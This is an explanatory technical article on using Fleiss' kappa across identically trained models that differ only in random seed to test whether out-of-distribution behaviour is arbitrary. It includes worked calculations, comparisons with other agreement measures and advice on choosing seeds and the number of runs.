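# Agreement between training runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, as a test for arbitrary behaviour outside the training distribution

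## Why identically trained models can differ on unfamiliar inputs

Agreement between training runs indicates how much a neural network's answers depend on chance. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights, which training changes until the network gives good answers on a collection of examples. Parts of that process are random. If a developer trains the same network several times, changing only the random choices, the resulting models can score almost identically on ordinary test questions and still answer unusual questions differently. When their answers differ, the training data did not determine the answer, and any one model's answer is partly luck. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic from psychiatry and biostatistics, measures how much the models agree beyond what chance alone would produce.

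### What the seed controls

A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting number called the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Training uses these numbers to set the initial weights, to shuffle the examples, and often for dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. A run is one complete training from one seed, and the word also refers to the resulting model.

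The seed sometimes affects training in only some of these ways. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started 100 runs from the same copy of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. Their seeds changed only the order of the new training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier added to BERT. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) gave all the initial weights of a speech recognition model the same values in every run. When they retrained four seeds with dropout off, 78% of the spread between seeds remained on their main measure. This points to the order of the examples, although they did not control the order in which the graphics processors add up numbers, which can also vary.

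### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data, even if the model wasn't trained on those particular inputs. Out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from the training data. Most standard test sets are in-distribution because their makers collect one pool of examples and hold some back for testing.

In the task that McCoy and colleagues chose, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the training data, the first sentence often does imply the second when they share most of their words, so a model can score well by counting shared words. This is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but is not the intended one. The out-of-distribution test contained pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer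 visited the doctor". All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the in-distribution test, but their accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%.

### Why the data can leave the answer open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard account of why identically trained models can differ on unfamiliar inputs. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The procedure selects only for that score, so it cannot pick out the model that will also behave well on data from other sources.

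Their simplest illustration needs no neural network. In a basic model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average length of an infection. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections I grows as

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.5 per day with D = 5 days and β = 0.4 per day with D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the full model, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 40% with the second. More data from the same early weeks would barely help distinguish them. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D, an arbitrary setting in the fitting software, determined the forecast.

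Neural networks have the same problem on a much larger scale because they often have more weights than training examples. In a simplified network that D'Amour and colleagues analysed mathematically, two models with different random first layers had indistinguishable error on familiar data. Yet a small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one model's error, could triple that error while barely changing the other's.

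They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. They measured accuracy on the ordinary test images, on versions with heavy artificial corruption, and on ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 runs |
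|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.759 | 0.001 |
| Pixelated | 0.197 | 0.024 |
| Altered contrast | 0.091 | 0.008 |
| Motion blur | 0.100 | 0.007 |
| Altered brightness | 0.607 | 0.003 |
| ObjectNet | 0.259 | 0.002 |

Pixelation is the extreme case, so 0.024 is not typical of corrupted images. A run's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on the corrupted ones, so a developer could not have picked the robust runs in advance.

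The ObjectNet row shows a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.002, but the runs often gave different labels to the same image. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of runs disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Some of that gap comes from the choice of object classes, since pairs already disagreed on about 25% of the ordinary images from classes that the two collections share. Models with similar accuracy can therefore disagree often, which is the main reason to compare their answers input by input. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which one model is right on exactly half the test inputs and another is right on exactly the other half. Both score 50%, but they disagree on every input.

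Larger models and more data reduce the effect but don't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the image test with a bigger network that had first trained on 300 million images, and pairs of runs still disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images, compared with 6% of ImageNet images. Ginjala and colleagues found the same pattern across six seeds of a current speech model. Word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech. The seed that scored best on the familiar recordings scored worst on Common Voice. When they roughly doubled the training audio and made it more varied, the seed still affected gaps between demographic groups, but less than before.

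### What disagreement shows

If several runs train on the same data with the same procedure and reach about the same score, but answer a new input differently, the data cannot have determined the answer, because only the seed changed. The scores must be similar because a run that failed to train will also disagree with the others, whether or not the data determined the answer.

Runs can agree even when the training data doesn't determine the answer, because they share an architecture, a training method and perhaps pretrained weights, any of which can lead every run to the same answer. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues called retraining with new seeds a "conservative indicator" of underspecification. A small sample of runs can also miss rare behaviour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 512 agents to find a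 white line in a simple maze and found one that, unlike all the others, competently and consistently chose a white gem over a yellow line. A random sample of ten of those agents would include that one about 2% of the time.

For example, a classifier might be trained on pictures of red squares labelled A and blue circles labelled B. A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour would both fit the training data perfectly, but the shape rule would label a blue square A and the colour rule would label it B.

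Suppose five runs out of ten label a blue square A and the other five label it B. The answer is arbitrary, since another seed could easily have produced the other one. But the runs may not be guessing. Each may apply its rule consistently to every blue square, large or small, upright or tilted, whereas a guessing run would answer A to one blue square and B to the next with no consistent rule behind the difference. Whether an answer is wrong depends on what the developer meant by the labels. If A meant "square", the five runs that answered A are right, but their answers are just as arbitrary as the wrong ones. If all ten runs had used colour instead, their answers would all be wrong without being arbitrary.

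Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, then offered each a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many went for the green line and others for the yellow gem, and most still moved through the maze competently. The researchers argue that this was mostly a split between colours, rather than between shape and colour. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. They concluded that agents relying on green tended to pick the green line, and agents relying on red tended to pick the gem. A further test on plain black backgrounds supported this, though an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained only about half of the variation in its choice between a red line and the yellow gem. Disagreement can therefore establish that the training data left a question open, but an observer may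 still be wrong about which question it was.

### The four possible outcomes

On any given input, a training run may agree or disagree with the others, and its answer may be right or wrong.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs agree** | Sound generalisation, or a shortcut that happens to work on this input | A shared mistake |
| **Runs disagree** | A lucky seed | An unlucky seed |

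Agreement between training runs distinguishes consistent behaviour from arbitrary behaviour, but telling right answers from wrong ones requires knowing the correct answers. A partial exception is that when only one answer can be correct and two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

Shared mistakes are common enough to matter. On the in-distribution test of McCoy and colleagues, all 100 runs were right on 6,526 of 9,815 examples, all 100 were wrong on 526, and the runs were split on the remaining 28%. Some of the 526 are probably mislabelled in the dataset rather than misjudged by the runs. The share of shared mistakes is much larger on ObjectNet. Pairs of runs agreed on 49% of those images, but the average run was right on only 26%, so pairs must have given the same wrong label to at least 23% of the images.

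D'Amour and colleagues call this sort of failure structural, to distinguish it from underspecification. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so training pushes every run towards the same bad rule, and comparing seeds will not reveal the problem. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) found that some pairs of chest X-ray models agreed closely but performed badly, while others performed well but disagreed. Those models were trained on data from different hospitals, so seeds alone did not cause the differences between them, but agreement is also an unreliable sign of good performance when only the seed differs.

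### Where the practice came from

Kappa was originally a statistic for two raters, and *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) still described it that way. In 1971, Joseph Fleiss published a version for any number of raters and applied it to psychiatrists' diagnoses of patients. If several psychiatrists diagnose the same patient differently, the diagnosis depends on which psychiatrist the patient happens to see. Similarly, if training runs that differ only in their random seed classify the same input differently, the classification depends on the seed.

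Machine learning researchers first used kappa for a different purpose, to study committees of classifiers that vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, treated classifiers as raters and computed kappa on whether each was right or wrong. Low agreement can be useful in a committee, since classifiers that all make the same mistakes cannot correct each other. Cohen and colleagues also described their X-ray networks as raters, and used the two-rater kappa. Networks that differed only in seed had kappas between 0.75 and 0.86, which the researchers took as a ceiling for agreement between networks trained on different datasets.

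Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, came closest to the test described here by computing Fleiss' kappa on the mistakes of language models that differed only in seed. Du and Nguyen later computed kappa on the predictions themselves, as one of seven measures of instability across 20 seeds, but they were studying training stability and used in-distribution test data. Other papers use parts of the method. *Task Discovery* (2022) uses agreement between separately trained networks on unseen images to judge whether networks can generalise a given labelling of the images. *LAION-C* (2025) applies the two-rater kappa to out-of-distribution images, comparing the errors of different model families with those of humans. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports Fleiss' kappa across repeated outputs from language models, which measures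 how consistently an already trained model labels a text but not the effect of the training seed.

No published paper appears to use kappa across seeds mainly to diagnose out-of-distribution behaviour, and the test has no standard formulation. Its experimental design comes from work on underspecification, and its statistic comes from psychiatry. The idea of combining them comes from a few papers mainly about other questions.

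## Computing Fleiss' kappa from a table of predictions

Fleiss' kappa can be computed from a table of votes alone. Each row is an input, each column is a possible answer, and each cell holds the number of runs that gave that answer to that input. If five runs split three to two on a blue square, its row contains a 3 and a 2. The table doesn't record which run gave which answer or which answers are correct.

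### The formulas

Suppose R runs each answer N inputs, and let nᵢⱼ be the number of runs that give answer j to input i, so that every row adds up to R. The agreement on input i is the fraction of pairs of runs that give it the same answer:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (R(R − 1))

Here Σⱼ means a sum over the possible answers. Raw agreement is the average of these values over all inputs:

Pₒ = (1/N) Σᵢ Pᵢ

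Chance agreement depends only on the column totals. If pⱼ is the fraction of all NR votes that went to answer j, then two votes drawn at random from anywhere in the table match with probability

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

Kappa is the improvement on chance agreement, divided by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the runs agree on every input and 0 when raw agreement equals chance agreement. *Agreement between raters and groups of raters* (Vanbelle, 2009) gives the minimum as −1/(R − 1), which is −0.25 for five runs and −0.11 for ten. Kappa reaches that minimum when the runs split in the same proportions on every input. If only one answer appears in the whole table, chance agreement is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so kappa is undefined.

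Correcting for chance can reverse which of two questions has the higher agreement. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports raw agreement and kappa for several facts that a language model extracted from research papers, averaged over ten repetitions. Raw agreement was higher on whether a data repository was available (0.92) than on whether the paper cited its data (0.69), but kappa was lower (0.36 compared with 0.49). These averages imply that chance agreement was about 0.87 for the repository question, because one answer was so common, and about 0.38 for the citation question.

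### A worked example

Suppose five runs of a classifier choose between answers A and B on six in-distribution inputs and six out-of-distribution inputs.

| Input | In-distribution votes (A, B) | Agreement | Out-of-distribution votes (A, B) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 1.0 | 3, 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5, 0 | 1.0 | 2, 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 0.6 | 4, 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0, 5 | 1.0 | 3, 2 | 0.4 |
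| 5 | 0, 5 | 1.0 | 2, 3 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1, 4 | 0.6 | 1, 4 | 0.6 |
| **Total or mean** | 15, 15 | 0.867 | 15, 15 | 0.467 |

Five runs make ten pairs. When four runs answer A and one answers B, the four make six matching pairs, so agreement on that input is 6/10. A three-to-two split gives three matching pairs among the three runs and one between the other two, so agreement is 4/10.

Both sets of inputs drew 15 votes for A and 15 for B. Chance agreement is therefore the same for both:

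Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5

The two kappas are

κ (in-distribution) = (0.867 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.73

κ (out-of-distribution) = (0.467 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.07

A raw agreement of 0.467 may sound like a fair amount of agreement, but five runs choosing between two answers can't score below 0.4, however evenly they split. Kappa makes it plain that these runs agreed slightly less often than random votes would. (Six inputs are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real test.)

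The same formulas work for any number of answers. Vanbelle shows that the overall kappa is a weighted average of separate kappas, one for each answer against all the others, with weight pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) for answer j. In a made-up table of four raters, ten subjects and three possible answers, the separate kappas are 0.253, 0.278 and 0.206, and the overall kappa is 0.247. The separate kappas are worth computing because runs may agree well on when to give one answer but poorly on when to give the others.

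Some models can assign several labels to one input, but Fleiss' kappa requires each run to assign exactly one category per row. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* therefore treats each of 11 labels as a separate choice between "present" and "absent" and computes a kappa for each.

### What kappa measures

With two answers and many runs, kappa has a simple meaning. Let vᵢ be the vote share of answer A on input i, and let p be the average vote share over all inputs. Two runs give input i the same answer with probability

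vᵢ² + (1 − vᵢ)² = 1 − 2vᵢ(1 − vᵢ)

Raw agreement is the average of this over inputs, and chance agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p). Putting both into the formula for kappa and cancelling the 2s gives

κ = 1 − [average of vᵢ(1 − vᵢ)] / (p(1 − p))

The average of vᵢ² is p² plus the variance of the vote share, so the average of vᵢ(1 − vᵢ) is p(1 − p) minus that variance. Therefore

κ = Var(v) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is the largest variance that vote shares with average p can have, which occurs when either all or none of the votes on each input are for A. Kappa is the fraction of that maximum that the runs' vote shares reach. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a population model for κ as a coefficient of reliability*, proposed this ratio as the definition of kappa, at a time when statisticians generally defined it by how it is computed.

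The ratio needs a correction when there are only a few runs. Five coin flips per input will produce some rows with four heads and some with one, so the observed vote shares vary even if the input has no effect at all. This noise adds about p(1 − p)/R to the variance. If F is the variance of the observed vote shares divided by p(1 − p), the formula for Fleiss' kappa amounts to

κ = (R·F − 1) / (R − 1)

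In the worked example, F is 0.787 for the in-distribution inputs, and the correction lowers it to 0.73. For the out-of-distribution inputs, F is 0.147, less than the 0.2 that coin flips would produce on average, so kappa is negative.

Kraemer derived another reading of kappa, which may be easier to use. If we sort the inputs by one run's answers, kappa is the average vote share for A on the inputs that this run called A, minus the average on the inputs that it called B. It measures how well one run's answer predicts another's. In the in-distribution table, when one run answers A, another run answers A 87% of the time. When one run answers B, another answers A 13% of the time, and the difference is 0.73. In the out-of-distribution table the figures are 47% and 53%, so knowing one run's answer doesn't help to guess another's.

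Kappa can therefore detect guessing. If each run answers without regard to the input, every input has the same underlying vote share, so the variance and kappa are both zero. Partial guessing gives values between 0 and 1. In a simple model from *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, every rater gives the right answer with the same probability q, independently of the others. If A is the right answer for half the inputs, the formula reduces to κ = (2q − 1)².

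| Probability that a run is right | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |

In this model, kappa falls quickly as the runs become less accurate. When runs are right three times out of four, kappa is only 0.25.

A kappa near zero can mean that the runs are guessing, but Kraemer points out that it can also mean that the inputs hardly differ. A hundred near-identical blue squares may all get the same vote share, which leaves no variance between inputs, whether or not the runs are guessing. The vote share is also constant if the runs split between a shape rule and a colour rule, as in the earlier example, and the two rules give different answers on every input.

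Averaging over several runs can make up for a low kappa, but not for a kappa of zero, because then the inputs have no effect on the votes. With R runs, the fraction of the variation in observed vote shares that reflects real differences between inputs is Rκ / (1 + (R − 1)κ). Kraemer gives the same formula for averages of numerical measurements, with an example in which a single measurement has a reliability of 0.40, an average of three has 0.667 and an average of five has 0.769.

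### Why correct answers stay out of the table

None of these formulas uses the correct answers, which is a strength when nobody has labelled the unfamiliar inputs. If the right answers to the six in-distribution inputs are A, A, A, B, B, B, then 28 of the runs' 30 votes are correct. If the right answers are B, B, B, A, A, A, only 2 votes are correct, but kappa is still 0.73. In the simple model too, runs that are right 10% of the time have the same kappa as runs that are right 90% of the time.

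To test for arbitrary answers, the table should hold the answers themselves, even when labels are available. Khurana and colleagues used "right" and "wrong" instead because they were studying mistakes. With the first set of correct answers above, that would turn the six in-distribution rows into (5, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1), (5, 0), (5, 0) and (4, 1). Raw agreement is still 0.867, but nearly all the votes are now in one column, so chance agreement rises to 0.876 and kappa drops from 0.73 to −0.07, even though the predictions are the same. The new kappa measures whether the runs make mistakes on the same inputs, and here the only two mistakes fell on different inputs.

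### Other measures of agreement

The simplest alternative to kappa is average pairwise disagreement, which is 1 minus raw agreement. In the worked example, it is 13% in-distribution and 53% out-of-distribution. It shows how often retraining would change an answer. Engineers use a closely related measure called churn, the fraction of predictions that change when a new version of a model replaces an old one. The disagreement expected from guessing varies with the number of answers, from 50% with two equally common answers to 90% with ten, whereas kappa is close to zero in both cases. Pairwise disagreement and kappa come from the same table, so there is little reason not to report both.

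Cohen's kappa compares two runs at a time, and a researcher can average it over all pairs. It calculates chance agreement from each run's own proportions of answers, while Fleiss' kappa pools the votes, so the results differ when runs favour different answers. If one run answers A to everything and another answers B to everything, Cohen's kappa is 0, because two raters with those habits would never match by chance either. Fleiss' kappa is −1, because the pooled votes are half A and half B, and chance would make half the answers match. Between training runs, such differences come from the seed, so a test for arbitrary behaviour should count them as disagreement, as Fleiss' kappa does.

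Vanbelle considers Fleiss' kappa incorrect when the same raters judge every item, as training runs normally do. This objection is stronger for a fixed panel, such as the three reference laboratories in one of Vanbelle's examples, than for seeds, which represent all the other seeds a developer might have used. Fleiss' kappa also often differs little from the average of Cohen's kappa over pairs of raters. For those laboratories, which tested 28 syphilis samples, the values were 0.676 and 0.679 respectively. Blackman and Koval (1993) proved that Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, the two-rater statistic that Fleiss generalised, are equivalent in large samples under Kraemer's model.

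Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from the study of media content, copes with missing answers. A language model might refuse a question, for example, or reply with something that fits none of the categories. Alpha ignores inputs with fewer than two usable answers and gives the others weight according to how many answers they have. (Vanbelle also sets out a version of Fleiss' kappa for unequal numbers of raters.) When no answers are missing, the two statistics are nearly the same:

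1 − α = (1 − κ)(NR − 1) / (NR)

Kappa and alpha differ slightly because kappa's chance term includes matches between a vote and itself. Random votes therefore give a kappa slightly below zero on average, about −0.03 for a table of 30 votes split evenly, while alpha averages exactly zero. In the worked example, alpha is 0.74 in-distribution and −0.03 out-of-distribution. The difference between kappa and alpha is negligible with ten runs and a thousand inputs.

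These measures use only the final answer, whereas Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each answer. For two runs on one input, it is the mean distance between each run's probability distribution and the average of the two distributions. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The difference between comparing answers and comparing probabilities matters most near the boundary between two answers. If one run gives A a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they choose different answers, but their divergence is only 0.0003. If one run gives A 99% and another gives it 51%, they choose the same answer, but their divergence is 0.27. Divergence can therefore reveal that runs differ before any answer changes. But computing it requires the probabilities, and if users see only the final answer,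 what matters to them is whether that answer changes, even if the probability only moves from 51% to 49%.

### How Du and Nguyen compared the measures

Du and Nguyen compared several of these measures. They trained the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on three small language tasks. In RTE the model decides whether one text implies another, in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. They used 20 seeds for each combination of model and task. The test sets were small, with 139, 204 and 522 examples respectively.

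Their seven measures differ in level of detail. The coarsest is the standard deviation of the overall score. Pairwise disagreement and Fleiss' kappa use the predicted answers, and Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the probabilities. SVCCA, orthogonal Procrustes distance and linear CKA compare representations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes an input.

Nobody knows the true instability of a group of models, so Du and Nguyen borrowed tests of validity from measurement theory:

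- **Do related measures agree?** The three representation measures gave similar patterns across BERT's layers, with correlations above 0.77. There were too few models and tasks to run this check on the prediction measures.
- **Can a measure tell failed runs from successful ones?** Du and Nguyen raised the learning rate until 9 to 13 runs out of 20 failed. Failed runs barely move from their pretrained weights, so their representations should differ less from each other. Procrustes distance and linear CKA showed this, but SVCCA did not in the lower layers. The test did not cover the prediction measures.
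- **Is a measure stable across samples?** They recalculated each measure on four random halves of each test set, and the results changed very little.

The only formal test of kappa shows that the result doesn't depend much on which familiar examples the researcher picks. The test doesn't show that kappa detects arbitrary behaviour.

Du and Nguyen then used six of the measures, leaving out SVCCA, to compare ordinary training with four methods intended to make training more stable. They trained with ten seeds for each. Which methods appeared to work sometimes depended on the measure. One method, Mixout, randomly resets parts of the network to their pretrained values during training. For BERT on MRPC, Mixout looked the most stable of the five by standard deviation in score, at 0.7 points against 1.2 for ordinary training. But by pairwise disagreement it was the second least stable, at 8.8% against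 9.1% for ordinary training and 7.1% for the best method.

Their kappa figures have a problem. For BERT with ordinary training on RTE, they give a pairwise disagreement of 0.138 and a value of 0.139 for 1 − κ, and the two are almost equal throughout their results. The formula that they print doesn't allow this. It implies that

1 − κ = pairwise disagreement / (1 − Pₑ)

With two possible answers, chance agreement is at least 0.5, so 1 − κ must be at least twice the pairwise disagreement. Kappa on RTE can then be no higher than about 0.72, but the reported value corresponds to 0.86. A chance agreement of 1/139, where 139 is the number of test examples, would reproduce the reported figure. The calculation may have summed over inputs instead of answers, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, the reported kappas hardly correct for chance, so the finding that kappa and pairwise disagreement rank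 training methods in nearly the same order is weak evidence about kappa.

The rest of their comparison doesn't depend on that calculation. To see when the measures agree, they resampled each group of ten models 1,000 times and correlated the measures across the resampled groups. Measures with a similar level of detail tended to agree, and agreement was higher where the models were less stable. Across combinations of task and training method, the correlation between the standard deviation of scores and the average agreement among measures was 0.73 for BERT and 0.65 for RoBERTa. Large differences between models show up on any measure, but small differences may show up only on the more detailed measures.

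Du and Nguyen recommend using several measures together, especially when the models look stable on one of them. If computing power is limited, they suggest using one prediction measure and one representation measure, since measures of the same type give largely the same information. A test for arbitrary answers needs the prediction measure, because two networks can have different representations and still give the same answer to every input. Their results also suggest that the choice of measure matters less on unfamiliar inputs, where runs usually differ more, but they did not test unfamiliar inputs.

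## Choosing the runs, the test inputs and the answers to compare

A kappa of 0.4 can mean different things depending on the runs compared, the test inputs and how the researcher sorted the outputs into answers. These choices are best made before training starts, since changing any of them afterwards can change the result.

### Which random choices to vary

In the simplest design, each run gets its own seed for everything random about training, including any random cropping or rotation of images. Kappa then reflects the combined effect of all this randomness.

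Varying one source of randomness at a time may not show which one matters, because their effects are hard to separate. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that all the sources make the final models vary by about the same amount. In one experiment, the researchers changed a single weight by one bit, the smallest change the computer can store, and kept everything else identical. This produced roughly as much variation in performance as any other source. Training amplifies small differences, so almost any random change is enough to produce a different model.

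The same seems to hold for out-of-distribution behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks on a puzzle about brackets, using five sets of initial weights and three data orders for each of 18 configurations. Initial weights and data order had similar effects on out-of-distribution accuracy, and the largest differences exceeded 90 percentage points.

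Initial weights and data order also interact. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained small networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, then taught them to find the angle between two lines that connect cities. The training examples for this new task used cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them, and the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups. For ten seeds, Yang and Park trained every combination of initial weights and data order. The best of the ten original seeds scored about 41%. Its initial weights averaged only 15% with the other data orders, and its data order averaged only 18% with the other initial weights. Across the ten seeds, the original score predicted neither average.

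*The FID Lottery* (2026) describes a similar interaction in an image generator. When only the random noise used in training varied, the spread in image quality between runs was 77% of the spread with everything varying. When only the initial weights varied, it was about 67%. Squaring these figures gives 59% and 45% of the variance, which total more than 100% even without data order. The shares don't sum to 100% because the effect of each source depends on the others. Varying only one source also understates the full spread.

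Data order alone can still decide whether a run generalises. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image models to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. They started from CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions. One version learned from pairs of squiggles and then judged handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs. Its median accuracy over five seeds was at least 96.7% on all three, but one of the five seeds did much worse on all three. A second type of network, trained on the handwritten characters, had two such seeds out of five. The researchers attribute this to data order, because the pretrained weights were the same in every run. (This assumes that the small output layer they added also started from the same values each time.)

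Even the method of shuffling the training data can affect the result. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen inputs with a structured data order but 0.30% with ordinary random ordering. An arbitrary order also worked if it stayed fixed. All runs in a test should therefore use the same shuffling method and differ only in the random numbers it uses.

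### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Many models are pretrained on a large, general collection of data, then fine-tuned on a particular task. Each stage has its own random seed. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers often repeat only the fine-tuning, starting from one published model.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, measured how much disagreement this misses. They pretrained BERT 25 times, which took about four and a half days per run on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and fine-tuned the resulting models several times. Then they counted how often two runs with different fine-tuning seeds gave the same answer. Their test data included HANS, the set of sentence pairs described earlier, where counting shared words can mislead.

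| Test examples | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all examples | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, examples where word overlap misleads | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Sellam and colleagues emphasised that the gap between the columns is wider on the misleading examples, at 6.4 points compared with 3.5. In proportion, however, the effect of pretraining is the same. Sharing a pretraining seed reduced disagreement from 9.9% to 6.4% in-distribution and from 18.1% to 11.7% on the misleading examples, a reduction of about 35% both times. Repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed about a third of the disagreement on either set. (These are raw agreement figures, and converting them to kappa would require the proportions of each answer.)

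Pretraining mattered more in Yang and Park's networks. They chose 43 pretraining seeds at random, fine-tuned the network from each one with ten different seeds, and found that the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. They also report 90% from another experiment, but they chose its seven pretraining seeds to span the range from best to worst, which inflates the figure.

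Whether to repeat pretraining depends on the purpose of the test. A company that plans to fine-tune a published model will never redo the pretraining, so varying the fine-tuning seed is enough. Testing a claim about what the training data determine also requires new pretraining runs with different seeds. If those are too expensive, the researcher should describe the result as agreement between fine-tuning runs and expect full retraining to produce less agreement.

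Some studies vary both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed in a grid. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) used 100 BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. A grid like this lets researchers measure agreement separately for pairs of runs that share a pretraining seed and pairs that don't. Pooling all the pairs gives a figure that is hard to interpret. For example, with two pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning runs from each, 20 of the 45 pairs share a pretraining seed. Pooled agreement on the misleading HANS examples would then be about 85%, although runs with different pretraining seeds agree only 82% of the time.

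The training runs should differ only in their seed. In the study by Li and colleagues, every one-layer network trained with weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero, learned the same rule. Without weight decay, 18 out of 30 learned a different one. A researcher who mixed the two groups would mistake the effect of weight decay for the effect of the seed.

### How many runs

With R runs, each run is in 2/R of the pairs. One unusual run therefore affects 40% of the pairs when there are five runs and 20% when there are ten.

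Khurana and colleagues show how misleading a small set can be. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and tested it on 872 held-out sentences. For each seed they trained one ordinary version and one whose weights were averaged from several points late in training. They expected weight averaging to make the runs more alike. To check, they marked each answer right or wrong and computed Fleiss' kappa on the marks.

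| Runs included | Ordinary training | Weight averaging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 0.206 | 0.247 | 0.041 |
| First five, without seed 0 | 0.227 | 0.360 | 0.134 |
| All ten | 0.398 | 0.438 | 0.040 |
| All ten, without seed 0 | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.023 |

Seed 0 was an outlier, with 91% accuracy when the others scored 94% or 95%. Without it, weight averaging seemed to raise kappa from 0.23 to 0.36 over four runs, but only from 0.39 to 0.41 over nine. If the researchers had stopped after five seeds and dropped the outlier, they would have reported a large benefit that mostly disappears with more runs.

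Adding the five extra seeds also raised the kappa for ordinary training from 0.23 to 0.39, a bigger change than any apparent effect of weight averaging. One likely reason is that kappa on mistakes depends on very few sentences. Excluding seed 0, each ordinary run made only 43 to 51 mistakes.

The runs with weight averaging differed in learning rate as well as seed. Khurana and colleagues chose the rate for each run separately, using the same 872 sentences, and three of the ten runs got a higher rate than the rest. Some of the disagreement between those runs may come from the learning rate.

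The number of runs also determines how rare a behaviour the test can detect. If a fraction q of all seeds lead to some behaviour, the probability that none of R runs shows it is (1 − q)^R.

| Share of seeds with the behaviour | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
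| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |

In the same-different study, one squiggle-trained run in five generalised badly. If that is the true rate, a researcher who trained five runs would have about a one in three chance of seeing no bad runs. Ten runs seems a sensible minimum for kappa, though this is a judgement rather than an established threshold. Ten is still too few to reliably catch behaviour that appears in one seed in twenty.

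### Which runs to exclude

A run that failed to train can badly distort the results from a small set of runs. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), one of three language models of the same size had gone wrong in training, and its results looked qualitatively different from the others'. Deciding what counts as failure is difficult.

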